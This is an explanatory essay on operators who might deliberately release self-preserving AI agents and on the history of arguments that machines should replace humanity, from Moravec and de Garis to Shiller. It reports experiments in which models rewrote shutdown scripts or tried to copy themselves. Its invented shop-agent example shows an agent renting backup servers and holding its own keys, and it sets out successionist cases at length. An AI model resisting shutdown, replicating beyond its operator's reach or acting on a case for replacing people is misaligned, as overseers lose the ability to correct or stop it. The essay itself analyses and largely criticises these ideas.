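# Releasing self-preserving AI on purpose: why operators might do it, how they weigh the risk, and the case for replacing humanity

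## What it means to release a self-preserving AI on purpose

Releasing a self-preserving AI on purpose means starting an AI system knowing that it will act to keep itself running and that nobody may be able to stop it later. Most research on uncontrollable AI concerns accidents, in which a system escapes human control despite its developers' efforts to prevent it. A smaller body of writing concerns people who would allow or arrange this. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warned that "some operators may want to deliberately deploy self-preserving AI systems". They suggested that some operators might not understand how large the risk is, or might accept it for profit or to cause harm. Others might want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, to replace humanity.

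An operator here is the person or organisation that starts an AI system and could at first stop it. The operator need not have built the underlying model, so a hobbyist who rents a model from an AI company and gives it a task is also an operator. Operators usually start an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. Agents spread quickly in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw agents, which became popular that year and which researchers have linked to a number of security problems.

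A self-preserving AI acts to keep itself running, either because someone told it to or because its goal requires it. The term doesn't mean that the AI has feelings. Plenty of ordinary software restarts itself after a crash, but this isn't a concern because the software does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. A self-preserving AI might avoid being switched off by moving to another computer or disabling the shutdown command.

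Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which the agent must copy its application code, the software environment it runs in and its model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that hold the model's abilities) without human supervision. Many agents could not do this because they don't have their weights and instead send requests to a model on a company's servers. Such an agent can install its program and memory on a new machine and keep working, but the company can still cut off both copies at once.

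### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Self-preservation can appear in a system even if nobody programs it in. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues this with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it will rank any action that leads to a shutdown very low. To use invented numbers, if the robot expects to win a hundred more games by staying on, then a manoeuvre that cuts the chance of a shutdown by ten percentage points is worth ten wins, and the robot should carry it out whenever doing so means giving up fewer than ten wins. The same reasoning applies to a system that sells shoes or looks for new medicines. Omohundro also warned in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that such a robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Researchers call subgoals like these instrumental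 because they are valuable only for what they help to achieve.

The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) had the opposite intuition, writing in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, and that computers do not mind being switched off. That may well be true, but the chess robot could resist shutdown without minding it. It needs only a goal and some ability to predict what serves that goal. A better reason for doubt is that the claim has exceptions, as the word "almost" indicates. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that conflict with the drives, such as using as few resources as possible, and Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. The argument therefore concerns the default behavior of systems that plan well enough to anticipate a shutdown.

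*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI self-preservation that became possible only with language models. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions, which suggests that this behaviour depends a good deal on how a company trains its model. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of the tests.

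The experimenters built these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies of replication had conflicting results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since reported autonomous replication, which makes that rating out of date. It treats people who deploy such agents as a separate threat from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and describes additional barriers to the latter.

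The chess robot's reason to survive is instrumental, because staying on matters only for the games it makes possible. When the tournament is over, or a stronger robot can play the remaining games, that reason weakens or disappears. If an operator makes survival the goal itself, finishing a task doesn't remove the reason to stay on, and earning money or finding new computers becomes a means of surviving. People might give an AI such a goal because they would be happy to see it replace humanity or, as Bengio and colleagues point out, simply because they would like to talk to something more human.

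### Three routes to an AI that nobody controls

An AI can escape from developers who meant to keep it under control. A criminal can use one as a weapon and then lose control of it, or never care about controlling it. An operator can also release one knowingly, without necessarily wishing anyone harm.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes local control of an AI system from general control. Local control belongs to the people legally responsible for the system, while general control is lost only when no human can control it. An operator who throws away the password gives up local control at once, but general control may remain for as long as a hosting company can shut the system down.

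*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was an early paper to treat deliberate action as a separate cause of danger. It sorts dangerous systems by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, when a system modifies itself) and by timing (before or after deployment), which makes eight pathways. The "on purpose, before deployment" pathway includes military robots, software for committing crimes, and sabotage by an insider. The "on purpose, after deployment" pathway includes hackers and users who give a safe system harmful orders, as well as people who help a confined AI escape its developers' laboratory, perhaps because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

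Yampolskiy considered deliberate design the most dangerous cause, because someone who sets out to build a dangerous system can include every fault that otherwise arises by chance. Deliberate design also escapes the common reply that AI's dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never materialise, since the engineer intends the danger. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, took Yampolskiy's scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. But "on purpose" is too broad a category here, because it includes both thieves and people who want to free the AI.

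Some later classifications have no category for someone who releases such an AI on purpose. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks into misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm; misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong goals despite good human intentions; and systemic risks, which no single actor intends. Someone who releases an unstoppable agent for profit or out of curiosity, expecting that it will probably hurt nobody, fits none of these well, though Grey and Segerie do warn that many risks straddle their categories. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came closer to covering this case by separating systems designed or instructed to undermine human control from systems that do so without such instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed possible motives, among them malice and the belief that less human control would be good,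 and acknowledged significant uncertainty about how common they are. The review by Uuk and colleagues excluded deliberate design, so its cautious ratings concern whether an AI would escape people who are trying to keep control of it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI can actively undermine human control only if it has the capabilities to do so, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. In an escape, all three have to come together despite the developers' efforts. But an operator who wants the agent to persist can supply the propensity with an instruction and the opportunity with a server and some money, which leaves capability as the main obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further, arguing that one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. That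 is true only if the agent can also withstand everyone else who could shut it down, including the companies that supply its computing power.

### Four grades of intent

In an invented example, Hugh sells old maps online and sets up an agent to run the shop. The agent answers customers, bids at auctions and pays for the server it runs on. Hugh has told it to make the shop as profitable as it can over the coming years.

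Suppose Hugh doesn't know that the agent resists being stopped. He shuts down the server before a long holiday and comes home to find the shop still trading. The agent is running on a second server, which it rented months earlier to avoid losing sales in an outage. Hugh has started a self-preserving AI, but he has not released one on purpose.

Now suppose Hugh saw all this in a trial run and launched the agent anyway, because the shop makes good money and he thinks he can always cancel the credit card. The software and the instruction are the same as before, but Hugh now knows how the agent behaves, and that makes the release deliberate. It is still deliberate if he badly underestimates the danger, so this step includes both operators who misjudge the risk and operators who weigh it and go ahead.

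At the next step, Hugh is old, has no heirs and wants the shop to outlast him. He gives the agent its own funds and then removes his means of stopping it. The technology for this exists. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run on sealed hardware and generate their own cryptographic keys there, so even the person who deployed them can't extract the keys or sign on their behalf. An agent that also earns enough to cover its running costs comes close to what *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines as a system that sustains its own operation without ongoing human participation. It would halt if it ran out of money, but anyone, anywhere, could restart it by sending more.

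"Loss of control" is a poor description of Hugh's position at this point. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that one party can have it while another has lost it. By that definition Hugh is in control up to the end, since the shop carries on as he intended. His neighbours, and whoever the agent deals with after his death, have lost some control. Hugh need not bear them any ill will. Someone who has grown attached to an agent and thinks it deserves to continue would act in much the same way.

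In the last version, Hugh believes that machines should take over from people, and the maps are now only a source of funds. He instructs the agent to spread to as many computers as it can, take over decisions that people make today, and not give them back. His belief is a form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of life. Most people who hold this view may never release such an AI.

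The four steps rank Hugh's intentions, not how much damage he does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity" that only did some research on nuclear weapons and posted a few tweets. A far more capable agent could do serious harm without its operator ever suspecting it would. Wanting an agent to last and wanting it to displace people are also closer in their effects than in their motives. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself has reason to end its dependence on the humans who could switch it off, and in the extreme case to eliminate them. If that is right and the agent were powerful enough, Hugh could bring about the last outcome even if he only wanted his shop to stay open.

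### Enhancement, merger and replacement

Wanting machines to replace people is different from wanting technology to change people, although the two hopes share a vocabulary and some history. Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines transhumanism as the view that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition, especially through technologies that eliminate aging and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Transhumanists want humans to live longer and better lives, which does not require an AI that nobody can stop. Someone who hopes to live for several centuries has more to lose from such an AI than most people do.

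Merger with machines is harder to classify. It might mean connecting brains to computers, or uploading, which would reproduce the workings of a person's brain in software. Uploading would be an extreme form of enhancement if the upload were the same person as the original, but whether it would be is an old philosophical question. If it is a different person and the biological original dies, a machine with the original's memories has replaced them.

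AI successors that replace humanity might learn from human writing and carry on human science or art, but no living person becomes one of them. People might survive alongside them in a lesser role, or die out.

Some definitions of transhumanism do not exclude replacing humanity with AI. The philosopher Max More's 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, refers to continuing the "evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form", guided by life-promoting principles and values. A world populated only by AI could arguably fit that definition. Some transhumanist writing also counts wholly artificial minds among the possible "posthumans", along with uploads and heavily modified humans. A person who accepts the transhumanist label may therefore hope for enhancement, merger or replacement, and finding out which requires asking what they think should happen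 to the people now alive.

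## The first arguments that machines should inherit the Earth, 1988 to 2005

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines built by humans to take humanity's place, and he welcomed the prospect. He argued that besides their genes, people pass on culture, meaning everything they learn from one another, through brains, books and computers. Culture still needs living humans, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can carry on without human biology. Moravec called this handover a "genetic takeover".

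He also thought that biological inheritance was bad for minds, because a person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what the person has learned is lost at death. Machines that inherited human culture could preserve that learning.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his *Robot* (1998), Moravec suggested giving living humans a comfortable retirement by creating "tame" superintelligences and inducing them to support us, much as some grown children look after elderly parents. But he thought the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond human constraint, and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". A description of *Robot* on the bookselling site AbeBooks adds that many of our descendants would seek immortality by uploading themselves into computers and becoming "ex humans".

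Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage from Moravec's *Robot* in which machines displace humans through market competition rather than violence. Robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford the necessities of life. Moravec compared this to the extinction of most South American marsupials within a few thousand years of competitors arriving from the north over a land bridge. He thought governments could delay this outcome by taxing the robots and supporting people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

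Moravec both predicted that machines would replace humanity and recommended it. He thought intelligent machines were inevitable, barring a cataclysm, because each step towards them benefits whoever takes it. In the synopsis, people can arrange a better retirement, but nobody asks for their consent to retire.

### Turning into the machines

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) agreed with Moravec that robots would inherit the Earth, but he expected people to become the robots. He started from the problem of death. Better health care has raised the average lifespan, but the maximum still seems to stop near 115 years. Surgeons already replace some worn-out organs, and he thought engineers would eventually replace the brain as well. A working copy would only need to reproduce each part's important effects on the other parts. It might not need much storage either.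 Minsky cited experiments in which people retained no more than about two bits per second, and calculated that learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a century comes to about three billion bits, which is less than a compact disc holds.

If this worked, and if the copy were the same person as the original, living people would survive as machines. Minsky therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

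Minsky uses "mind-children" both for people who have replaced their own parts and for newly designed minds, which might think a million times faster than we do. He asks how many of these new minds we should produce and who should decide what they are like. Replacing people's parts extends their lives, but designing new minds doesn't extend anyone's, and those minds could displace people who never replaced their parts. His closing answer, that robots will inherit the Earth but "will be our children", covers both cases.

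When Minsky tried out these ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and about outliving their friends. Minsky was amazed. He suspected that they secretly felt they didn't deserve a long life, and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. A simpler reading is that they didn't want what he was proposing. His polls were informal, but they undermine the idea that conversion would include everyone. Minsky acknowledged that no popular ethical system was ready for such choices, yet he concluded that "our job" is to make sure evolution's work does not go to waste. He was therefore an advocate as well as a forecaster, though he argued more for converting humans than for letting them go extinct.

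### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains for a living, thought that superintelligent machines might exterminate humanity, and he wanted to build them anyway. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he foresaw a world divided over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far beyond the human level. Cosmists would want to build artilects and let them evolve freely, while Terrans would try to stop this to keep humans dominant on Earth. De Garis admitted "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist" in *The Artilect War* (2001), an early version of the book he published in 2005.

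De Garis did not claim to know what would happen to living humans. The artilects might leave for space and ignore us, or they might treat us as we treat mosquitoes. A Cosmist has to accept the risk of the second outcome but doesn't have to want it. That makes Cosmism the closest of these early positions to a deliberate release.

The case for taking that risk depends on how much an artilect is worth. De Garis wrote that to a Cosmist one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. If so, even a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of creating one would balance the lives of ten billion people, and almost any gamble would be justified. But he gave little reason to accept the number. In his later summary of *The Artilect War*, he estimated that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second and that a handheld artilect could process 10⁴⁰, which is the same ratio. Processing speed is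 a strange measure of moral worth, since nobody counts a person who thinks twice as fast as two people.

De Garis predicted that the dispute would end in war. Terrans would know that they could not win once artilects existed, so they would have to strike first, and Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He expected billions of deaths, extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Three wars are a poor basis for a forecast a century ahead, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the trend would predict. His reasoning about a first strike is better, although it assumes that neither side could accept a compromise or check what the other was building.

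Of the three writers, de Garis took consent most seriously. He wanted humanity to have the choice of stopping the Cosmists, and he used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out by them. He expected about 10% to say yes, but usually close to half did, even after he changed his talks to dwell on the horrors. He concluded that most people, like him, felt strongly both ways.

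These votes are weak evidence of what humanity as a whole thinks, because people who attend a talk on artificial brains are unusual and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis also never said how large the risk was. Even an honest majority would not remove the objection he gave to the Terrans, that Cosmists are "supremely selfish" because they gamble with other people's lives as well as their own. In 1990 he had suggested letting the Cosmists build artilects on a distant planet and "suffer the consequences", but he noted that the artilects might come back.

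People who hoped to merge with machines thought they could avoid this conflict. De Garis called them Cyborgs and considered the hope naive, since it would require everyone to convert at the same rate. He imagined a mother who adds a grain of advanced computing material to her baby's brain. Almost all of the child's thinking would then be artilect thinking, and Terrans would see the child as an artilect in disguise.

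Transhumanists of the time disagreed along similar lines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped for near immortality by merging with robotic technology and, according to Joy, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Others discussed AIs as a separate species. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Hal Finney (1997) told a transhumanist mailing list that AIs were "arguably our replacements". He recalled Moravec's suggestion that AIs living in space might leave the Earth alone for some time. Someone like Kurzweil could accept the risk of extinction for the sake of a much longer life, whereas Moravec could regard extinction itself as a reasonable end for a successful species.

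### The claim that AIs are our children

People have continued to compare AI to children since the books that made the comparison popular, among them the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) urges readers to free "our artificial descendants" to choose what they will become. Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, according to one guest, the host marvelled that those present were in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

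The comparison is appealing because every generation gives way to the next and nobody calls this a catastrophe. The publisher's description of *Robot* quotes Moravec's reason for it, that intelligent machines will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". The first two are plausible, especially for systems that learn from human writing. Sharing our values matters most and is the hardest to guarantee. De Garis pointed out in 1990 that a machine which keeps redesigning itself might lose whatever sympathy for humans its makers had given it. He didn't think we could count on gratitude to parents either.

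Even if robots shared our values, displacing us would not make them our heirs. Suppose a lodger reads a family's letters, learns their trade and comes to love the same music, then stops paying rent and changes the locks while they are out. He has learned a great deal from them, but he hasn't inherited the house. Children usually inherit when their parents die of something else or choose to hand things over, whereas in Moravec's market people can no longer afford to live because of the robots.

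People may also have biological children, who would lose their place to the mind children as surely as their parents would. Calling AIs "our" children treats everyone as a parent, though most people on Earth would have had no part in creating the machines that displaced them and never agreed to have them.

Biology gives another reason for doubt. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss. Relatedness is one half between parent and child, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Between a human and an AI, relatedness is zero. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that AIs would have more kinship with one another than with us, so any family feeling among them would probably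 work against humans. Civil wars show that a shared culture doesn't reliably keep the peace, which weakens a reply Moravec could make, that culture is the inheritance that counts and AIs may share plenty of it.

Joy rejected the comparison to children even for people who upload themselves. He thought a robotic existence would be so unlike a human one that the robots "would in no sense be our children". That goes too far if an upload would keep a person's memories and attachments. The comparison may partly hold for other AIs too, because their makers may owe them care if they turn out to have interests. But parents' duty to care for their children doesn't require them to die, and it certainly doesn't require them to give up their neighbours' lives.

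### The claim that evolution points this way

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, drew a "loose parallel" between the development of robots and the evolution of animals. Industrial machines without computers behaved about as flexibly as single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots resembled simple invertebrates. He expected machines with reptile-like skills to become possible within a decade or so, followed by robots that learn like mammals. Even if correct, this forecast of robots' abilities would not by itself be a reason to welcome them.

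An evolutionary trend implies a duty only if whatever evolution tends to produce is good. Joy quotes a counterexample from the engineer Eric Drexler, who imagined tiny self-copying machines that outcompete every plant and bacterium and reduce the living world to dust. Such machines "might be superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable". Anyone who agrees with Drexler needs another standard for judging successors, and the direction of evolution adds nothing to that standard.

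Moravec's own conclusion also conflicts with an appeal to evolution. At the end of *Mind Children*, he wrote that humans now had enough foresight to guide a process that had until then been blind. If people can guide evolution, they can choose a different direction for it, and if they can't guide it, there is no point in recommending any direction.

Minsky argued that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in evolution's struggle. That is true, but those creatures weren't working towards machine minds, or towards us. Someone who wanted to honour them could just as well protect living species.

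De Garis made the same point with a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. There will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven. He argued that if this would be a tragedy, refusing to build artilects would be one too, even though the rise of complex life "was no picnic for the bacteria". The story is persuasive partly because its readers exist only because complex life evolved. But bacteria had no plans, and no hopes for their children, and complex life never replaced them, since they still live almost everywhere. De Garis also conceded that humans are unable to recognise the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven, so he was asking people to risk everything they value for something they could not understand.

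The idea persists in debates about AI safety. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among ethical objections to worrying about AI.

Hendrycks argues against the appeal to evolution by considering how selection would shape the AIs themselves. Natural selection operates, with or without genes, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. He argues that the agents that spread best will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they propagate themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

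He gives the example of companies that tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". Agents given the laxer rule have more options, so they should do slightly better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population starts with equal numbers of each kind, and that in every round the lax agents grow by 10% while the number of strict agents stays the same. The lax agents make up 52.4% of the population after one round, 72% after ten, and more than 99% after fifty. This can happen even if nobody prefers lawless agents, as long as people keep copying whatever performs best.

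Selection could instead favour agents that are honest and easy to switch off, if customers choose them, just as breeding has made dogs friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps an agent spread, but he points out that merely seeming useful helps too, and that an agent that is inconvenient to switch off will tend to outlast one that isn't. He also expects competition to weaken human oversight. How far he is right depends on how carefully people choose. Moravec made a similar concession when he wrote that tame superintelligences would need "diligent maintenance".

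Selection of this kind would be bad for the successors as well. Animals have evolved claws, toxins and armour in arms races that cause suffering and often leave neither side better off. A generous population tends not to last, because a few selfish members do better than the rest and multiply. AIs competing in the same way could end up in permanent conflict. Hendrycks argues that if they can suffer, this would be no better for them than for humanity. Anyone who hopes for happy successors therefore has a reason to restrain evolution. They also have little reason to hurry. Hendrycks reckons that by going slowly, a spacefaring civilisation would lose a few galaxies a year at worst, which is trivial compared with the chance of ruining its whole future.

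This is a strong reply to anyone who would release machines and trust evolution to do the rest. It is weaker against someone who wants to design a successor carefully and protect it from competition. That person must defend replacement on other grounds, such as the successors' welfare.

### Joy's proposal to give the technology up

Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more interested in whether anyone could build machine successors safely than in whether they would be valuable. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable and had found it hard. It seemed arrogant to him for people who struggle to make simple things work to design a robotic "replacement species". He was most afraid of self-replication, because a robot that copies itself can soon be everywhere, while a bomb explodes only once. He also expected advances in robotics, genetics and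 nanotechnology to put self-replicating technology within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities.

His answer was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and from the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons that followed. But he recognised that robotics would be harder to control. Companies were developing it for ordinary commercial purposes, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to be willing to report their colleagues.

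Joy's argument from unreliable engineering should trouble even people who would welcome machine heirs, because a badly built heir might preserve nothing they care about. It won't persuade someone who is content to see humanity end. Relinquishment would also have to bind people who already understand the danger, such as de Garis, who kept building artificial brains despite having nightmares about artilects killing his descendants.

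## The philosophical case for replacement and its critics, from 2017

Moravec, Minsky and de Garis defended machine successors mainly by appealing to evolution, to intelligence or to a comparison with children. In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller based his defence on welfare. He argued that once we can design artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that the Earth's resources can support them.

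### From a duty to future people to the end of humanity

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that we can fairly easily leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. He thinks we have such traits because evolution shaped us for survival rather than well-being, whereas a designer could aim at well-being directly.

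His main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so at fairly little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those future people will be. The last clause responds to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government must choose between coal and wind power. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so two centuries later, each policy would have produced an entirely different population. People born into the ruined climate can't complain that coal made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that anyone who thinks so should also accept a duty to make the future better.

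He gives two reasons for treating harm and benefit alike. First, a policy that changes who will exist makes no particular person's life better or worse. It brings one group into existence instead of another, so "don't choose the worse-off group" and "choose the better-off group" amount to the same instruction. Second, almost any large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly ever act. The second reason shows only that benefits can make up for harms, not that we must make sacrifices to produce benefits. For example, a parent can weigh the fun of a beach holiday against the risk of sunburn without owing the child a holiday.

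Shiller also draws on procreative beneficence, the principle that prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. The philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed it in 2001 for medical choices in human reproduction, and Shiller extends it to artificial children. He argues that parents should choose artificial children if they would have better lives than biological ones, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He doesn't rely on this principle alone because it concerns only the next generation, while a lasting utopia would benefit every later generation.

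Parents would give up much more by following the extension than by following the original principle. A couple choosing between embryos will have their own biological child either way, so they lose little by following Savulescu's advice. A couple who build an artificial child instead give up having a biological one. They may not mind, but the principle can't settle whether they should mind.

The last step is about resources. Humans need food and space, and have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. Artificial beings that needed neither could make the same resources go much further. Shiller concludes that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for artificial beings instead.

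Shiller's proposal excludes force and suicide. Either people would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he doesn't say that we are obliged to do it or that anyone should stop having children. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

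Some readers will take that footnote as a sign that a premise is false. Shiller allows for this, saying that sceptics can treat the whole argument as a reductio, a proof that some premise must be false because the conclusion is. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds, or that we will ever know we have. They could also argue that something in humans is irreplaceable, or that we don't owe future generations much.

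He also argues against improving humans instead of replacing them. He says our bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, and even perfect humans would need a lot of food and room. Designers could give artificial beings any flaws that make life richer, and he thinks it very unlikely that evolution has already given us the right amount of flaws such as cancer. To people who value humanity for the sake of diversity, he replies that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. This means he no longer calls for human extinction, but he would still transfer nearly everything humans now use to artificial beings.

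### Needing someone to come after us

Shiller's principle applies only if living people would lose little. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's work gives a reason to think they would lose a lot. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes two thought experiments from Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). In the first, you will live a long and normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone is infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler expects both to cause despair and to make much of what we do seem pointless. A cure for cancer matters less if nobody will need it, and artists lose their future audience. The infertility case involves no early deaths of people we love, so it more clearly suggests that we depend on there being people after us, even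 strangers.

Shiller recommends gradual extinction through voluntary infertility. If Scheffler is right, the last generations would suffer greatly. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, traces this worry to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* and notes that it troubles even some people who want humanity to end. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, has suggested that some new births might be justified to spare the final generation the worst of this suffering.

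Danaher makes an argument of his own that Shiller could use to avoid this difficulty. He argues that lives that continue after ours give our lives meaning, and that we have reason to protect whatever does that. We therefore have reason to create artificial offspring, because they are more likely than biological ones to keep such lives going. They could do without oxygen and water, and could live long enough to travel between stars. Creating them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy. To show that artificial offspring would serve as well as human ones, Danaher adapts Scheffler's first case. In his version, the next generation consists of humanlike artificial beings who share our values and hopes, and a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He expects you to feel about as much despair as in the original case.

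Many people probably would be upset, but that doesn't show that they regard the artificial beings as their successors. They might also be upset to learn that every whale will die a month after they do. A better test is whether artificial heirs would remove the despair in a world where everyone is still infertile. They might remove some of it, especially for scientists who mainly want somebody to finish their work. Torres quotes a later passage in which Scheffler lists what human extinction would take away, including singing, dancing, intimate friendship and family celebrations. Artificial beings could sing and have friends, but any families they had would not be our own.

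Danaher is concerned with the meaning of lives that people are living now, and he doesn't call for extinction. He says we can build the artificial path gradually while keeping the biological one. That is the sensible way to use his argument, since a second path makes the future safer only if the first stays open. His argument also doesn't support handing the world to a superintelligence, because he says it is "very important" that artificial offspring not differ drastically from us. He thinks their abilities should be within or slightly beyond the human range, since beings far above it might not care about our projects.

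### What the welfare calculation assumes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same resources can support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 5, or 100 billion artificial beings, each with a welfare of 8. The human world then contains 50 billion units of welfare and the artificial world contains 800 billion, or zero if the artificial beings feel nothing. If the probability that they feel anything is *p*, the expected welfare of replacement is 800 billion × *p*, which is greater than 50 billion whenever *p* is greater than 50/800, or 6.25%.

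At 7%, replacement has an expected total welfare of 56. Someone who wants only to maximise expected total welfare should then replace humanity, even though they believe there is a 93% chance that nobody will be left to feel anything. Small changes to the numbers make a great difference, so it matters where they come from, which is a separate question from whether such a gamble is ever reasonable.

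| Change to the example | Replacement wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| The resources support only 10 billion artificial beings | 62.5% |
| Beings that can feel have a 40% chance of a welfare of −8 | 31.25% |
| Each artificial being has a welfare of 8,000 | 0.00625% |
| Possible beings have no claim to be created | No value of *p* |

Most of the advantage comes from the number of beings rather than how well each lives, because the example uses total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. A hundred billion artificial beings with a welfare of 0.6 each would still have more total welfare than the humans, by 60 to 50. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a more extreme version of this problem, based on what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A billion humans live joyful lives, but a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living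 have more total welfare, so the AI outcome seems better under total utilitarianism. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on this result, because he compares good lives with much better ones.

The welfare of each being is also a guess, and nobody knows how to measure humans and machines on one scale. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, gives several reasons to expect "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with far more welfare than a human can have. Their welfare has no clear upper limit, and faster hardware could fit more experience into each hour. In the table, a welfare of 8,000 lowers the threshold to one chance in 16,000. If the method can justify ending humanity at those odds, it can justify it on almost any speculation about machine happiness, as long as the imagined happiness is large enough, which is a good reason not to trust the method with this decision.

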